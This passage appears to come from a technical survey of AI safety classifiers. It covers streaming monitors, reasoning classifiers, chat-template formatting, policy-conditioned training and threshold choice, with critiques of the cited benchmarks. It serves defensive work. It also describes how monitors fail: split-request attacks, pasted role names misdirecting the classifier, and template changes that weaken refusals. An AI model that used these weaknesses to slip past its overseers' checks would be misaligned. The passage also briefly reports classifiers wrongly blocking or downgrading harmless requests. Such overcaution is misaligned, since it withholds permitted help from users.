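3. A small network turns each marker's numbers into a score.
4. If only one label can be right, as with "safe" and "unsafe", a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. If several can apply, as with harm categories, each label gets its own sigmoid.

The classifier can judge safety, detect refusals, and name harm categories and jailbreak tactics in one pass. The training loss is the sum of categorical cross-entropy for tasks with one right label and binary cross-entropy for the others. The team shuffled the label order at every training step and dropped 15% of labels at random, so that the classifier wouldn't depend on one fixed list.

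The training data comes from WildGuard, with harm categories and jailbreak tactics that GPT-4.1 added. Although the label names are part of the input, the experiments only recombine tasks and labels that the classifier saw in training. Zaratiana and colleagues leave broader tests with other sets of labels for future work, so it isn't clear that a company could add a new category just by typing in its name.

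By default, the verdict is "unsafe" if the harm task picks any category except "benign", even if the safety task chose "safe". This rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, but lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation test. Letting jailbreak tactics overrule the verdict too increased the drop on OpenAI's test to 6.1 points. The team chose the default rule by its average score on the same benchmarks it reports, so the results are slightly optimistic.

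GLiGuard averaged 87.7% F1 on five prompt tests, compared with 89.4% for PolyGuard. On four response tests, it came second with 82.7%, behind Qwen3Guard's 84.1%. The response result depends heavily on one test, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scored 84.5% and the next-best classifier scored 70.5%. On the other three, GLiGuard averaged 82.1%, while Qwen3Guard averaged 88.6% and WildGuard 88.5%. The comparison may also mix two measures, because the competitors' scores are identical to those that Zhao and colleagues published as plain F1, whereas Zaratiana and colleagues describe all their results as macro F1.

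In their error analysis, Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard still reacts to single words and phrases. It flagged "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate, and it missed harmful requests inside long stories.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that another encoder family, also called GLiGuard, similarly trails larger decoders on responses and on languages other than English.

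### Checking an answer while the chat model writes it

Chat products usually display a model's answer as it is generated. Suppose the answer to the wifi prompt begins "The simplest way is to ask for the guest password" and then explains how to break into the network. A classifier that runs only on the full answer would classify it after the user has read the instructions, unless the product withholds the answer until the classifier has run.

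A generative classifier can check an unfinished answer at intervals, but it has to reread the text each time. With a check every 32 tokens, a 640-token answer needs 20 checks that process 6,720 answer tokens in total. Qwen3Guard's streaming version reads each token once and classifies it with a second head.

To train this head, Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each unsafe answer becomes unsafe. They estimated this in four steps:

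1. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it from there.
2. The generative version of Qwen3Guard judged the completed answers. A token passed this step if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judged the text up to that token without imagining what might follow. This step is needed because a model may continue a harmless opening with something harmful.
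4. The first token that met both conditions became the boundary. That token and all later ones got the answer's original label, and the earlier ones counted as safe.

The loss for each response token is the cross-entropy for the risk level, plus the cross-entropy for the category if the token isn't safe. The response loss is the average of these over all tokens. The labels come from models in the same family, so this method can pass on errors that the models share.

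False alarms accumulate when a classifier gives a verdict on every token, as they do when a text is split into chunks. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe tokens would stop 39% of safe 500-token answers if its errors were independent. The streaming version therefore flags an answer only when two consecutive tokens are classified as unsafe or controversial. This helps less if errors tend to occur on consecutive tokens.

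On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version averages an F1 of 81.1%, against 83.9% for the generative version. In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, the first token the streaming version flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe or controversial one. Finding the start of the harm was harder in answers that included a model's reasoning. In those answers, the streaming version detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

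When the monitor flags a token, the chat model can go back and try again instead of ending the answer. In one experiment that allowed up to five retries, the share of safe answers on the jailbreak test rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users would have waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences rather than single tokens, because a single token often means little. The chat model's text first goes into a hidden buffer. When a sentence ends, SentGuard reads the prompt and the answer so far, and estimates the probability that the answer is unsafe. If the probability is below a threshold, the user sees the sentence. The chat model writes the next sentence during the check, so the check usually adds no delay.

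SentGuard is a decoder with four billion parameters, trained on 62,000 full and partial conversations. Its training loss is next-token cross-entropy on full answers plus four times the same loss on unfinished ones. For unsafe answers, the team chose more unfinished versions that end near the first unsafe sentence.

Averaged over five test sets, one of which comes from the team's own data, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. On the other four sets, it caught an average of 90.7% within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version, and both wrongly flagged about 8% of safe answers, so SentGuard's advantage isn't limited to the team's own data. Yu and colleagues show that training on unfinished answers leads to earlier detection, but they don't give false positive rates for that comparison,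 so part of the gain could come from flagging more answers.

Each SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds. In a simulation with 16 short chunks per answer, pausing the chat model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Running the checks while the model kept writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model could finish a chunk before the previous chunk's check was done, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

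Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoid token labels altogether. They argue that a classifier trained on full answers already represents risk at each token, and they extract this information with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that translates a model's internal numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they take its highest activation in each of a set of safe and unsafe conversations, and compute

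s = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (standard deviation in unsafe + standard deviation in safe)

A feature with means of 3.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5 has s = (3.0 - 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 1.25. The monitor keeps the features with the highest s, typically 32. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its s, adds up the results, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. The method needs labelled conversations and a trained autoencoder, but developers can reuse a public autoencoder if it fits their model.

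Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard averages an F1 of 90.8% on three prompt tests, 6.4 points above the best competing streaming monitor. But their figures for Qwen3Guard are close to its loose-mode scores. Zhao and colleagues' strict-mode figures for the 4-billion-parameter streaming version average 90.7% on the same three tests, so the lead almost disappears. On responses, NExT-Guard's lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On that test, Fang and colleagues give the generative version of Qwen3Guard 63.2%, while Yu and colleagues give it 93.2%, a suspiciously large gap that probably comes from different samples or labels.

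In another test, people marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. NExT-Guard tended to stop near that token, whereas Qwen3Guard's streaming version often stopped too early. That is compatible with its 86% result, because a monitor can flag the right sentence before its harmful words appear.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some generative classifiers write a short explanation before the label. NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter classifier, gives the example of a user who asks how to shoplift and a chat model that declines. With reasoning switched on, the classifier writes that the user is asking for help with theft and that the chat model refused, then labels the prompt harmful and the response harmless. It writes only the labels when reasoning is switched off.

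A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was given the correct labels and wrote the explanations used for training. NVIDIA used versions shortened to one sentence so that the classifier would answer faster. The eight-billion-parameter AprielGuard also learned from explanations that a language model wrote after seeing the label and, for unsafe texts, the violated categories. The pipeline checked that each explanation ended with the right label. A classifier trained on such examples learns to give plausible reasons for its verdicts, but those reasons may not be what caused the verdicts.

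In the published tests, reasoning didn't make AprielGuard more accurate. On general safety tests, its F1 was 0.88 without reasoning and 0.87 with it. On records of AI agents at work, reasoning lowered F1 from 0.86 to 0.80 and recall from 77% to 67%. Version 3.3 of IBM's Granite Guardian also did slightly worse with reasoning. These tests mostly cover familiar kinds of harm. NVIDIA recommends reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies, such as a company's ban on investment advice, but its documentation includes no scores to support this.

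A decoder's later tokens can't change its earlier ones, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it is written first, and the user then waits longer for the verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a classifier from Alibaba, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, that gives its verdict with the first token and explains it only on request. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, suggest using plain labels for live traffic and reasoning selectively for audits and policy reviews.

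### What each design gives up

| Design | Long inputs | New policies | Explanation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a head | May need chunks | Needs retraining | Category scores at most | One pass, usually through a small model |
| Encoder that reads label names | The label list uses part of the window | Known labels can be recombined; new ones are largely untested | Category and jailbreak tactic | One pass, slower with more labels |
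| Decoder with a head | Usually a long window | Needs retraining | Category scores at most | One pass through a larger model |
| Generative classifier | Usually a long window | Developers can edit the instructions, with uncertain accuracy | Names a category | One extra step per token written |
| Streaming monitor | Judges before the answer is complete | Usually needs new labels for unfinished answers | Shows where the harm begins | Many verdicts per answer |
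| Reasoning classifier | 32,000 tokens in AprielGuard's training, 128,000 for NVIDIA's model | Some accept a written policy with each input | Written reasons | Usually the slowest |

A classifier's speed depends on how much text it generates as well as on its size. Zaratiana and colleagues timed classifiers on a 64-token input and found that GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 421. ShieldGemma, a Google classifier with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 milliseconds because it generates a single "Yes" or "No".

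Jeon and colleagues measured a larger gap. On a machine with eight graphics processors and a batch size of 8, the encoder Ettin-150M classified 245 conversations a second, while Llama Guard 4 classified 1.3. However, Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the encoder, so the gap reflects both size and design.

They also compared accuracy on 42,899 held-out examples, made by running attacks on four recent chat models. The two judges in the results below are members of the panel that labelled the training data.

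| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 | 5.1% |
| SorryBench judge | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 | 7.3% |
| Ettin-150M | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 | 4.8% |
| Ettin-400M | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 | 3.5% |

The best prompted judges did better than either encoder. Ettin-150M caught 58% of harmful examples and Llama Guard 4 caught 34%, with implied false positive rates of about 2% for both. The gap may be partly because the encoders learned from the panel's labels, whereas Llama Guard 4 applies Meta's policy.

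The larger encoder's lower F1 is mostly due to its threshold, which produced a false positive rate of about 10%. Across all thresholds, the two encoders rank harmful examples above safe ones nearly equally well.

The encoders had particular trouble with attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Ettin-150M missed 51% of the harmful answers from these attacks, and Ettin-400M missed 12%. The classifiers saw only the final question and answer, so a decoder would have lacked the same information, and Llama Guard 4, which is a decoder, missed 67%. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless treat the problem as a weakness of encoders.

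All these accuracy figures depend on the test labels, which, as noted earlier, mark too few examples as harmful to be the prompt labels the paper describes. Multiplying a classifier's precision by the share of examples it flags, then dividing by its recall, gives the share labelled harmful, which is 4.3% using Ettin-150M's figures and 4.8% using Ettin-400M's. The labels may describe responses instead, but then it isn't clear who or what assigned them. If a judge using AILuminate's method did, the AILuminate judge would rank first partly because its own method produced the labels. The speed measurements are unaffected because they don't use these labels.

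## Chat templates and the wording of the classifier's input

A transformer takes in a single sequence of tokens, so before a classifier can judge a conversation, software has to write out the speakers, the turns and any policy that applies as one string. A mistake at this stage doesn't usually cause an error message. The classifier still returns a verdict, but it may be wrong.

### Three layers called "template"

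Developers use the word "template" for three different parts of that string:

- The layout of the conversation, which shows who wrote what. A chat template does this with a fixed pattern of role names and special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure, such as the end of a turn.
- The instruction around the conversation, which states the task, the turn to judge and sometimes the policy.
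- The output format, which tells the classifier what to write, such as a single word or a list of fields.

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned chat model, so it has its own chat template. The instruction, the policy, the conversation to be judged and the output format all go into one user message in that template. Inside the message, the ordinary words "User" and "Agent" label the turns of the conversation. The chat model that took part in the conversation may use different special tokens, which don't belong in Llama Guard's input.

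Inan and colleagues trained one model to classify both prompts and responses. The instruction names either the "User" messages or the "Agent" messages as the ones to check, and this wording determines which task the model performs.

### One exchange in three forms

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the chat model answers "About eight minutes". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the complete input for Llama Guard 4. The input has these parts, in order:

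1. Special tokens that open a user's turn in the classifier's own chat template.
2. A sentence that asks for a check on the messages of one role.
3. The harm categories, between two tags that mark where the list begins and ends.
4. The conversation, between two more tags.
5. An instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from that role, and to answer "safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories on a second line.
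6. Special tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, where the classifier writes its verdict.

The tags in steps 3 and 4 are ordinary text, although they look like code. Some other classifiers use a plain transcript marked only with role names. Others use a text pair, in which an encoder receives the question and the answer with a separator token between them.

| | Llama Guard 4 | Plain transcript | Encoder's text pair |
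|---|---|---|---|
| The egg question | Follows the word "User" | Follows the word "User" | First text |
| The answer | Follows the word "Agent" | Follows the word "Agent" | Second text |
| Policy | Listed in the input | Usually only in the weights | Usually only in the weights |
| Which turn to judge | The instruction names the role | Depends on training, or on which tokens the software scores | Depends on training, or on which classification head the software reads |

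A developer can have Llama Guard 4 judge the question instead by changing "Agent" to "User" in the instruction and removing the answer. With a classifier that takes a text pair, the developer can leave the second text empty, but only if the training data included pairs like that.

Llama Guard's format has changed since 2023. The original policy had six harm categories, each with a list of things the model should not do and a list of things it can do. Llama Guard 4's default policy has 14 categories, and their descriptions list only what AI models should not create, so developers have to add any exceptions. The original instruction was to assess the "User" or "Agent" in the conversation as a whole, so a classifier that followed it could flag a harmless new message because of an earlier one. The newer format restricts the assessment to the last message, which is meant to prevent this.

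The category codes also changed meaning. The third category was criminal planning in the original example and is sex crimes in Llama Guard 4, so an application that turns codes into names has to use the list it sent.

### How a formatting mistake changes the verdict

Some texts are harmful only when a particular speaker writes them. "Send me your card number and I'll sort out the refund" is a scam if a chat model writes it, but a user may be quoting a suspicious message to ask whether it's genuine. If the software drops the role names or merges two turns, the classifier's input no longer shows who wrote the message.

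An empty response slot is harder to notice. The software may ask for a verdict on the last agent message but fail to insert the new answer. In a longer conversation, the classifier then judges the previous answer, which the user has already read. In a conversation with only one question, there is no agent message to judge. The classifier will probably still give a verdict, based on the user's message, and the application will record it as a verdict on the answer.

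Even when the format is right, the user's prompt can affect the classifier's verdict on the response too much. Refusing a harmful request is safe, but many training examples pair harmful requests with harmful responses, so a classifier can learn to judge the response by the request. Yu and colleagues instruct SentGuard to judge only the current agent response, not the user's query, and tell it that the response may be incomplete.

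Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, specify the judged text without relying on an instruction. Their classifier, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. To judge an answer, they add the label "unsafe" to the input, hide parts of the answer and measure how well the model restores them. They then repeat this with the label "safe". The score is

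s = log p(answer | prompt, unsafe) − log p(answer | prompt, safe)

and a positive score means "unsafe". If the log-probability of the answer is −43 with the label "unsafe" and −40 with the label "safe", s is −3 and the verdict is "safe". To judge the prompt, they hide parts of the prompt instead. The prompt is part of the context in both terms, so it affects the score only through how well each label helps explain the answer. Lek and colleagues report that prompts influence response verdicts less in LLaDA-Guard than in the classifiers they compared it with. The drawback is that each verdict takes several reconstructions under both labels.

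Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard with a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, which has to fit the policy, the conversation and the instructions. Truncating an overlong input at the end removes the newest message, the output format and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, while truncating it at the start removes the task and the policy. It is safer to drop the oldest turns of the conversation before inserting it into the template, although this can remove context that the classifier needs.

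The last token matters because many classifiers produce their verdict there. A generative classifier's score compares the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe" as the next token after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the most likely next token may be a line break or more of the user's message. If "unsafe" then has a probability of 0.0003 and "safe" 0.0001, the score is 0.0003 / 0.0004, or 0.75, which looks fairly confident. Software can catch this by also checking the sum of the two probabilities, which should be close to 1. In a decoder with a classification head, an extra line break or a padding token at the end can also produce a misleading score, because the head then uses a token that it wasn't trained to use.

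### Reading the output

The program that reads the verdict has to match the output format. For example, a search for "safe" also matches "unsafe". *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows Llama Guard 2 adding repeated and conflicting labels to its verdict, and Llama Guard 3 repeating "unsafe" when its input contained examples. Fine-tuning teaches a model the format. When Inan and colleagues gave the same task to Llama 2, the model underlying Llama Guard, without fine-tuning it, it produced only malformed output.

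Ghosh and colleagues have their classifier write up to three fields: the safety of the user's message, the safety of the response, and the harm categories. This gives both verdicts in one call, whereas Llama Guard needs two. But a decoder writes the fields in order, so its verdict on the response can depend on its verdict on the user's message. The score for the response also has to come from the position of the response label, not from the first token of the output. SentGuard writes its answer before its evidence, so an application can act before the classifier finishes writing.

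### Role names typed by a user

Suppose a customer asks for a summary of a support chat and pastes in the chat, which has lines that begin with "User" and "Agent". If the application inserts the customer's message into a plain transcript unchanged, a classifier that should judge the last agent message may judge one of the pasted lines instead. The application must treat everything in the customer's message as text the customer wrote.

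The tokenizer can prevent a user's text from producing special tokens. The software tokenizes that text separately, with special tokens switched off, so characters that look like an end-of-turn marker become ordinary tokens. It then adds the real markers based on its record of who sent each message.

This doesn't protect Llama Guard's section tags or role names, because they are ordinary text. An application can escape or replace matching text in user messages, but some of the classifier's training examples should then have the same changes. Tests should include harmless messages with pasted transcripts, to check that the pasted role names don't change which turn the classifier judges.

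### Training and use in the same format

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on inputs like those in the training data, and the format is part of every input. Developers therefore have good reason to use the same format in training and in the product. Few experiments seem to train the same safety classifier with and without a chat template while keeping everything else the same. The closest ones change the template of a chat model rather than a classifier, or change other things along with the template.

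Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions. They presented the instructions either in the model's own chat template or as plain text without special tokens, and tested every model with the chat template. In the table below, quality is the average overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L). The last three columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a test of chat models.

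| Chat model | Quality before | After plain text | After chat template | Harmful before | After plain text | After chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

For Llama, training on plain text improved quality only about half as much as training with the chat template. For Gemma it was about a sixth as much, and for Qwen a quarter. This suggests that much of what a model learns in one format doesn't carry over to another. But these results measure quality only in the chat format, so part of the gap could come from the chat template being better for training in general.

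Training with the chat template also weakened the models' refusals more, even though the training data was harmless. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's large safety losses occurred only when both the teacher and the student used the template. Llama also became much less safe on HarmBench when neither used it. When only one used it, the models stayed close to their original safety, and the results differed by at most two points depending on which one it was. These results support a narrower conclusion than Budathoki and colleagues' claim that the student's template matters more than the teacher's.

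The study suggests training on plain text and deploying with the chat template, so that the model keeps its earlier refusals. A safety classifier should instead use the same format in training and deployment, because the developer wants fine-tuning to change the model's behaviour in the format the product uses.

Budathoki and colleagues also removed parts of the template at test time. Without the user and assistant role markers, the original models' rates on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 22.3% for Llama, from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma and from 17.7% to 48.8% for Qwen. The requests and the models' weights were the same, so removing role markers alone can change safety behaviour considerably. It is unknown whether removing them affects a classifier's verdicts as much.

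### Training on several formats

Another option is to train the classifier on many formats so that it depends less on any one of them. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned that a classifier trained on prompts and responses can miss the same harm in a long conversation or in an AI agent's records. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, records of one agent using tools, and records of several agents working together.

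Besides the usual classification loss, they used a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing two forms of the same case similarly. The classifier turns each text i into a list of numbers zᵢ. If p is another form of the same case with the same label, the loss for that pair is

−log( e^(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ e^(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) )

The sum runs over the texts in the training batch that the method compares with i, including p. τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when zᵢ is close to zₚ and far from the vectors of texts from other cases.

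Pham and colleagues started from the smallest Qwen3Guard model and trained it on new data. F1 rose by 56.6 points on a test of agent records and by 60.5 and 18.3 points on two tests with policies in the input. On ordinary prompts and responses, it fell by only 0.35 points on average. These gains don't isolate the effect of format, because the new training data also included agent behaviour that differs in content from ordinary prompts, and Pham and colleagues replaced the written verdict with a classification head.

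*Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on Mistral AI's three-billion-parameter classifier, describes varying the format on a much larger scale. When a training example has both a prompt and a response, the pipeline randomly chooses one of seven families of layout. These include bracketed role names, XML-style tags, "Human" and "AI" labels, and the two texts without labels. The variation is meant to keep the classifier from depending on one set of delimiters, but the unlabeled layouts also train it to classify text without being told who wrote which part, which isn't always possible.

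Some designs work better without special tokens. Fang and colleagues wrap conversations in plain text for NExT-Guard, which detects risk using a sparse autoencoder, because developers usually train these autoencoders on random pieces of ordinary text, not on conversations with turns. Special tokens also often produce unusually large values inside the model, which can destabilise the extracted features. NExT-Guard scores only the words of the question and the answer, not the role labels. Fang and colleagues present these reasons as observations about autoencoders, so they aren't evidence that other classifiers should avoid chat templates.

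Format also affects comparisons between classifiers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which tests classifiers on inputs with retrieved documents, uses one Llama Guard-style instruction for every classifier and adds the special tokens that Llama Guard 3 and 4 require. This keeps the wording constant, but the instruction is unfamiliar to classifiers trained on a different one. Fang and colleagues instead used each competitor's official template where one applied. This is closer to how a company would use the classifiers, but it gives them different policies.

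### A policy in the weights or in the input

A developer can change a policy in the classifier's input by editing the text, but has to retrain the classifier to change a policy that is only in the weights. Editing the text helps only if the classifier uses it. If every training example contains the same policy, the text doesn't help distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones, so the classifier can get every label right while ignoring the policy text.

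Ghosh and colleagues trained a separate classifier on AEGIS2.0 with each of three versions of the policy text, and tested each classifier with the version it was trained on. One version lists the names of the 12 core categories, another adds the finer categories, and the third describes what the core categories forbid and allow. The scores are F1 averaged over four public tests, and those in the second column are for classifiers whose training data also included synthetic refusals.

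| Policy text | AEGIS2.0 data | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Names of core categories | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Names of core and finer categories | 80.3% | 80.8% |
| Core categories with descriptions | 79.3% | 81.2% |

The longer list did best at first, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to categories such as malware and phishing that occur in the test data. With refusals added, the same list did worst, though the scores were only half a point apart. The descriptions brought no consistent benefit, and they suspect that the underlying chat model had already learned what the category names meant. The descriptions also increased training time from 12 minutes to an hour per pass through the data. But each classifier was tested with the policy text it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier works when a company changes the text later.

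To make a classifier use the policy, the training data has to include texts whose labels change with it. Inan and colleagues did this for Llama Guard in three ways:

1. They removed random categories that the example didn't violate and kept the label.
2. They removed every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe".
3. They shuffled the category numbers, so that the classifier had to look up each number in the list.

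In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chat model suggests stealing one from a zoo. This violates the policy's category on criminal planning. If the policy no longer contains that category, the correct verdict for the same text is "safe". *LLaVAShield* (2025) uses the same idea as a test for conversations with images. It removes the violated rules from the input and counts how often the classifier still flags the conversation.

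Changing the policy text modestly improved Llama Guard's results on OpenAI's moderation test. Its AUPRC was 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with those categories plus descriptions and two to four examples for each. Llama Guard achieved most of this performance with its own policy, partly because that policy overlaps with OpenAI's. A policy that contradicts the original would be a more demanding test.

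Training on other kinds of rules also seems to help. Ghosh and colleagues added 1,080 conversations to the training data in which a chatbot had to follow instructions about its topic, such as booking an eye test. They then tested the classifier on categories that its training policy didn't contain. F1 rose from 72.2% to 74.8% on financial advice, from 87.5% to 89.0% on legal advice and from 89.5% to 94.1% on medical advice. The test prompts were synthetic, so the gains on real users' prompts may differ.

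### Classifiers built to follow new policies

OpenAI trained two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, to reason from a policy in the input before giving a label. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes an internal OpenAI test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right under all of them. With this training, the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, a large improvement over the 32.5% and 32.1% that the general-purpose models they came from scored with prompting alone.

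A score below 50% on this measure can still reflect high accuracy on each policy, because the model must be right under all the policies at once. A model that is right 90% of the time under each of seven policies, with independent errors, would be right under all seven only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy for a single policy is unknown. On two public tests, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat, the training raised F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

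OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. Developers can't rely on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to quote the policy correctly, because it can include invented rules.

Shieldstral's input has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to judge. The instruction can also define what counts as unsafe, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. The score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as other generative classifiers use the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe". Shieldstral doesn't write out any reasoning.

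Its training set has about 54.1 million examples. Most come from public datasets, whose labels the pipeline converts into questions and answers. The same harmful text appears with a question about the category it violates, answered "yes", and with questions about other categories, answered "no", so the classifier cannot predict the label from the text alone.

Another 4.4 million examples train the classifier to make finer distinctions. A language model receives a safe text and two neighbouring categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping. It rewrites the text to violate the first category but not the second, and writes a question about each category. The pipeline labels the first question "yes" and the second "no". It also adds questions about any broader categories that include the first, also labelled "yes".

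Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3% on a test of whether it can follow unfamiliar policies. Its developers designed a separate set of categories for the test and used different language models to generate the examples. The new categories make this a better test than one with the training questions, but the examples come from a method similar to the one used for the training data, which rewrites safe texts to fit one category and not its neighbour. Companies' own policies may contain exceptions, vague terms and overlapping rules, which the test's categories avoid by design.

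### How much the wording matters

The same policy can produce different verdicts when it is worded differently. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Sonnet, a general-purpose model, judged responses from six chat models using 12 versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, Sonnet classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful.

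Some of the 12 versions differed in structure, such as whether they asked for one overall judgment or several separate ones, and others differed only in phrasing. Phrasing alone accounted for most of the variation. Averaged over the six chat models, it moved the harmful rate by up to 10.8 percentage points, while the range across all versions was 13.4 points.

A fine-tuned classifier could be less sensitive than this, because its training ties the instruction to many labelled examples. But low sensitivity can also mean that the classifier ignores the policy, in which case its verdicts stay the same even when the rules change. A useful test therefore needs both paraphrases of the policy, which shouldn't change the verdict, and real changes to the rules, which should change it for the affected texts.

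To reduce sensitivity to wording, Shieldstral was trained on many phrasings of each instruction and question. Its policy test uses one fixed question per category, so the 91.3% result doesn't measure how well this worked. The training data also pairs strict instructions with datasets of jailbreaks and lenient ones with datasets on the quality of responses, so the classifier could learn to associate each strictness setting with a kind of text instead of learning to apply a stricter standard to the same text. A developer could test this by running the same borderline messages with strict and lenient instructions and checking whether the scores move in the expected direction.

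## Thresholds, calibration and running cost

An application that acts on a classifier's score needs at least one threshold. With a single threshold, the application blocks texts that score above it and allows the rest. With two, the application can allow texts that score below the lower threshold, block those above the higher one, and refer those in between to a person or a larger model.

### Choosing a threshold

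Developers choose a threshold using held-out data, which is labelled examples they didn't use for training. They count the misses and false alarms at several thresholds and decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the held-out data has 100 harmful prompts and 900 safe ones. The weighted totals below count each false alarm as 1.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 5 |
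|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36 | 46 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 9 | 34 | 134 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 27 false alarms but adds 15 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

The better threshold depends on what share of prompts are harmful. If 1% of real prompts are harmful, 10,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 safe ones. At the same error rates, the higher threshold still adds 15 misses but now prevents 297 false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

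A false alarm does less harm when a flag triggers something milder than blocking. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, a flag for possible spam or malware can add instructions to the chat model's prompt that steer its answer. Anthropic's products can also hand a request to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" at first triggered such a downgrade. A weaker answer to that question does less harm than a refusal, so a product that downgrades requests can use a lower threshold than one that blocks them.

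A classifier's misses do more harm when the chat model is more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers will therefore keep blocking some harmless requests.

Few developers can quantify the harm of missing an unsafe text, so many set a limit on the false positive rate and use the lowest threshold that stays within it. Checking a strict limit takes a lot of safe text. In 1,000 safe texts, a rate of 0.1% is one false alarm, and even a classifier with no false alarms on them could have a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

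Some classifiers produce scores that leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two classifiers for text and images, one that writes only a label and one that reasons first. Practically all of the reasoning classifier's scores (99.8%) were very close to 0 or 1, probably because its explanation had already determined the label. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, this classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

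If the score is a reliable probability p that the text is harmful, the threshold follows directly from the costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the text costs p · M on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) · A, so blocking is cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. If the application can also refer texts to a reviewer who is always right, and a review is 0.2 times as bad as a false alarm, it should allow texts that score below 0.01, block those above 0.8 and refer the rest.

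### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to the label it chose, so a score of 0.1 for "harmful" counts as 90% confidence in "safe".

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps:

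ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

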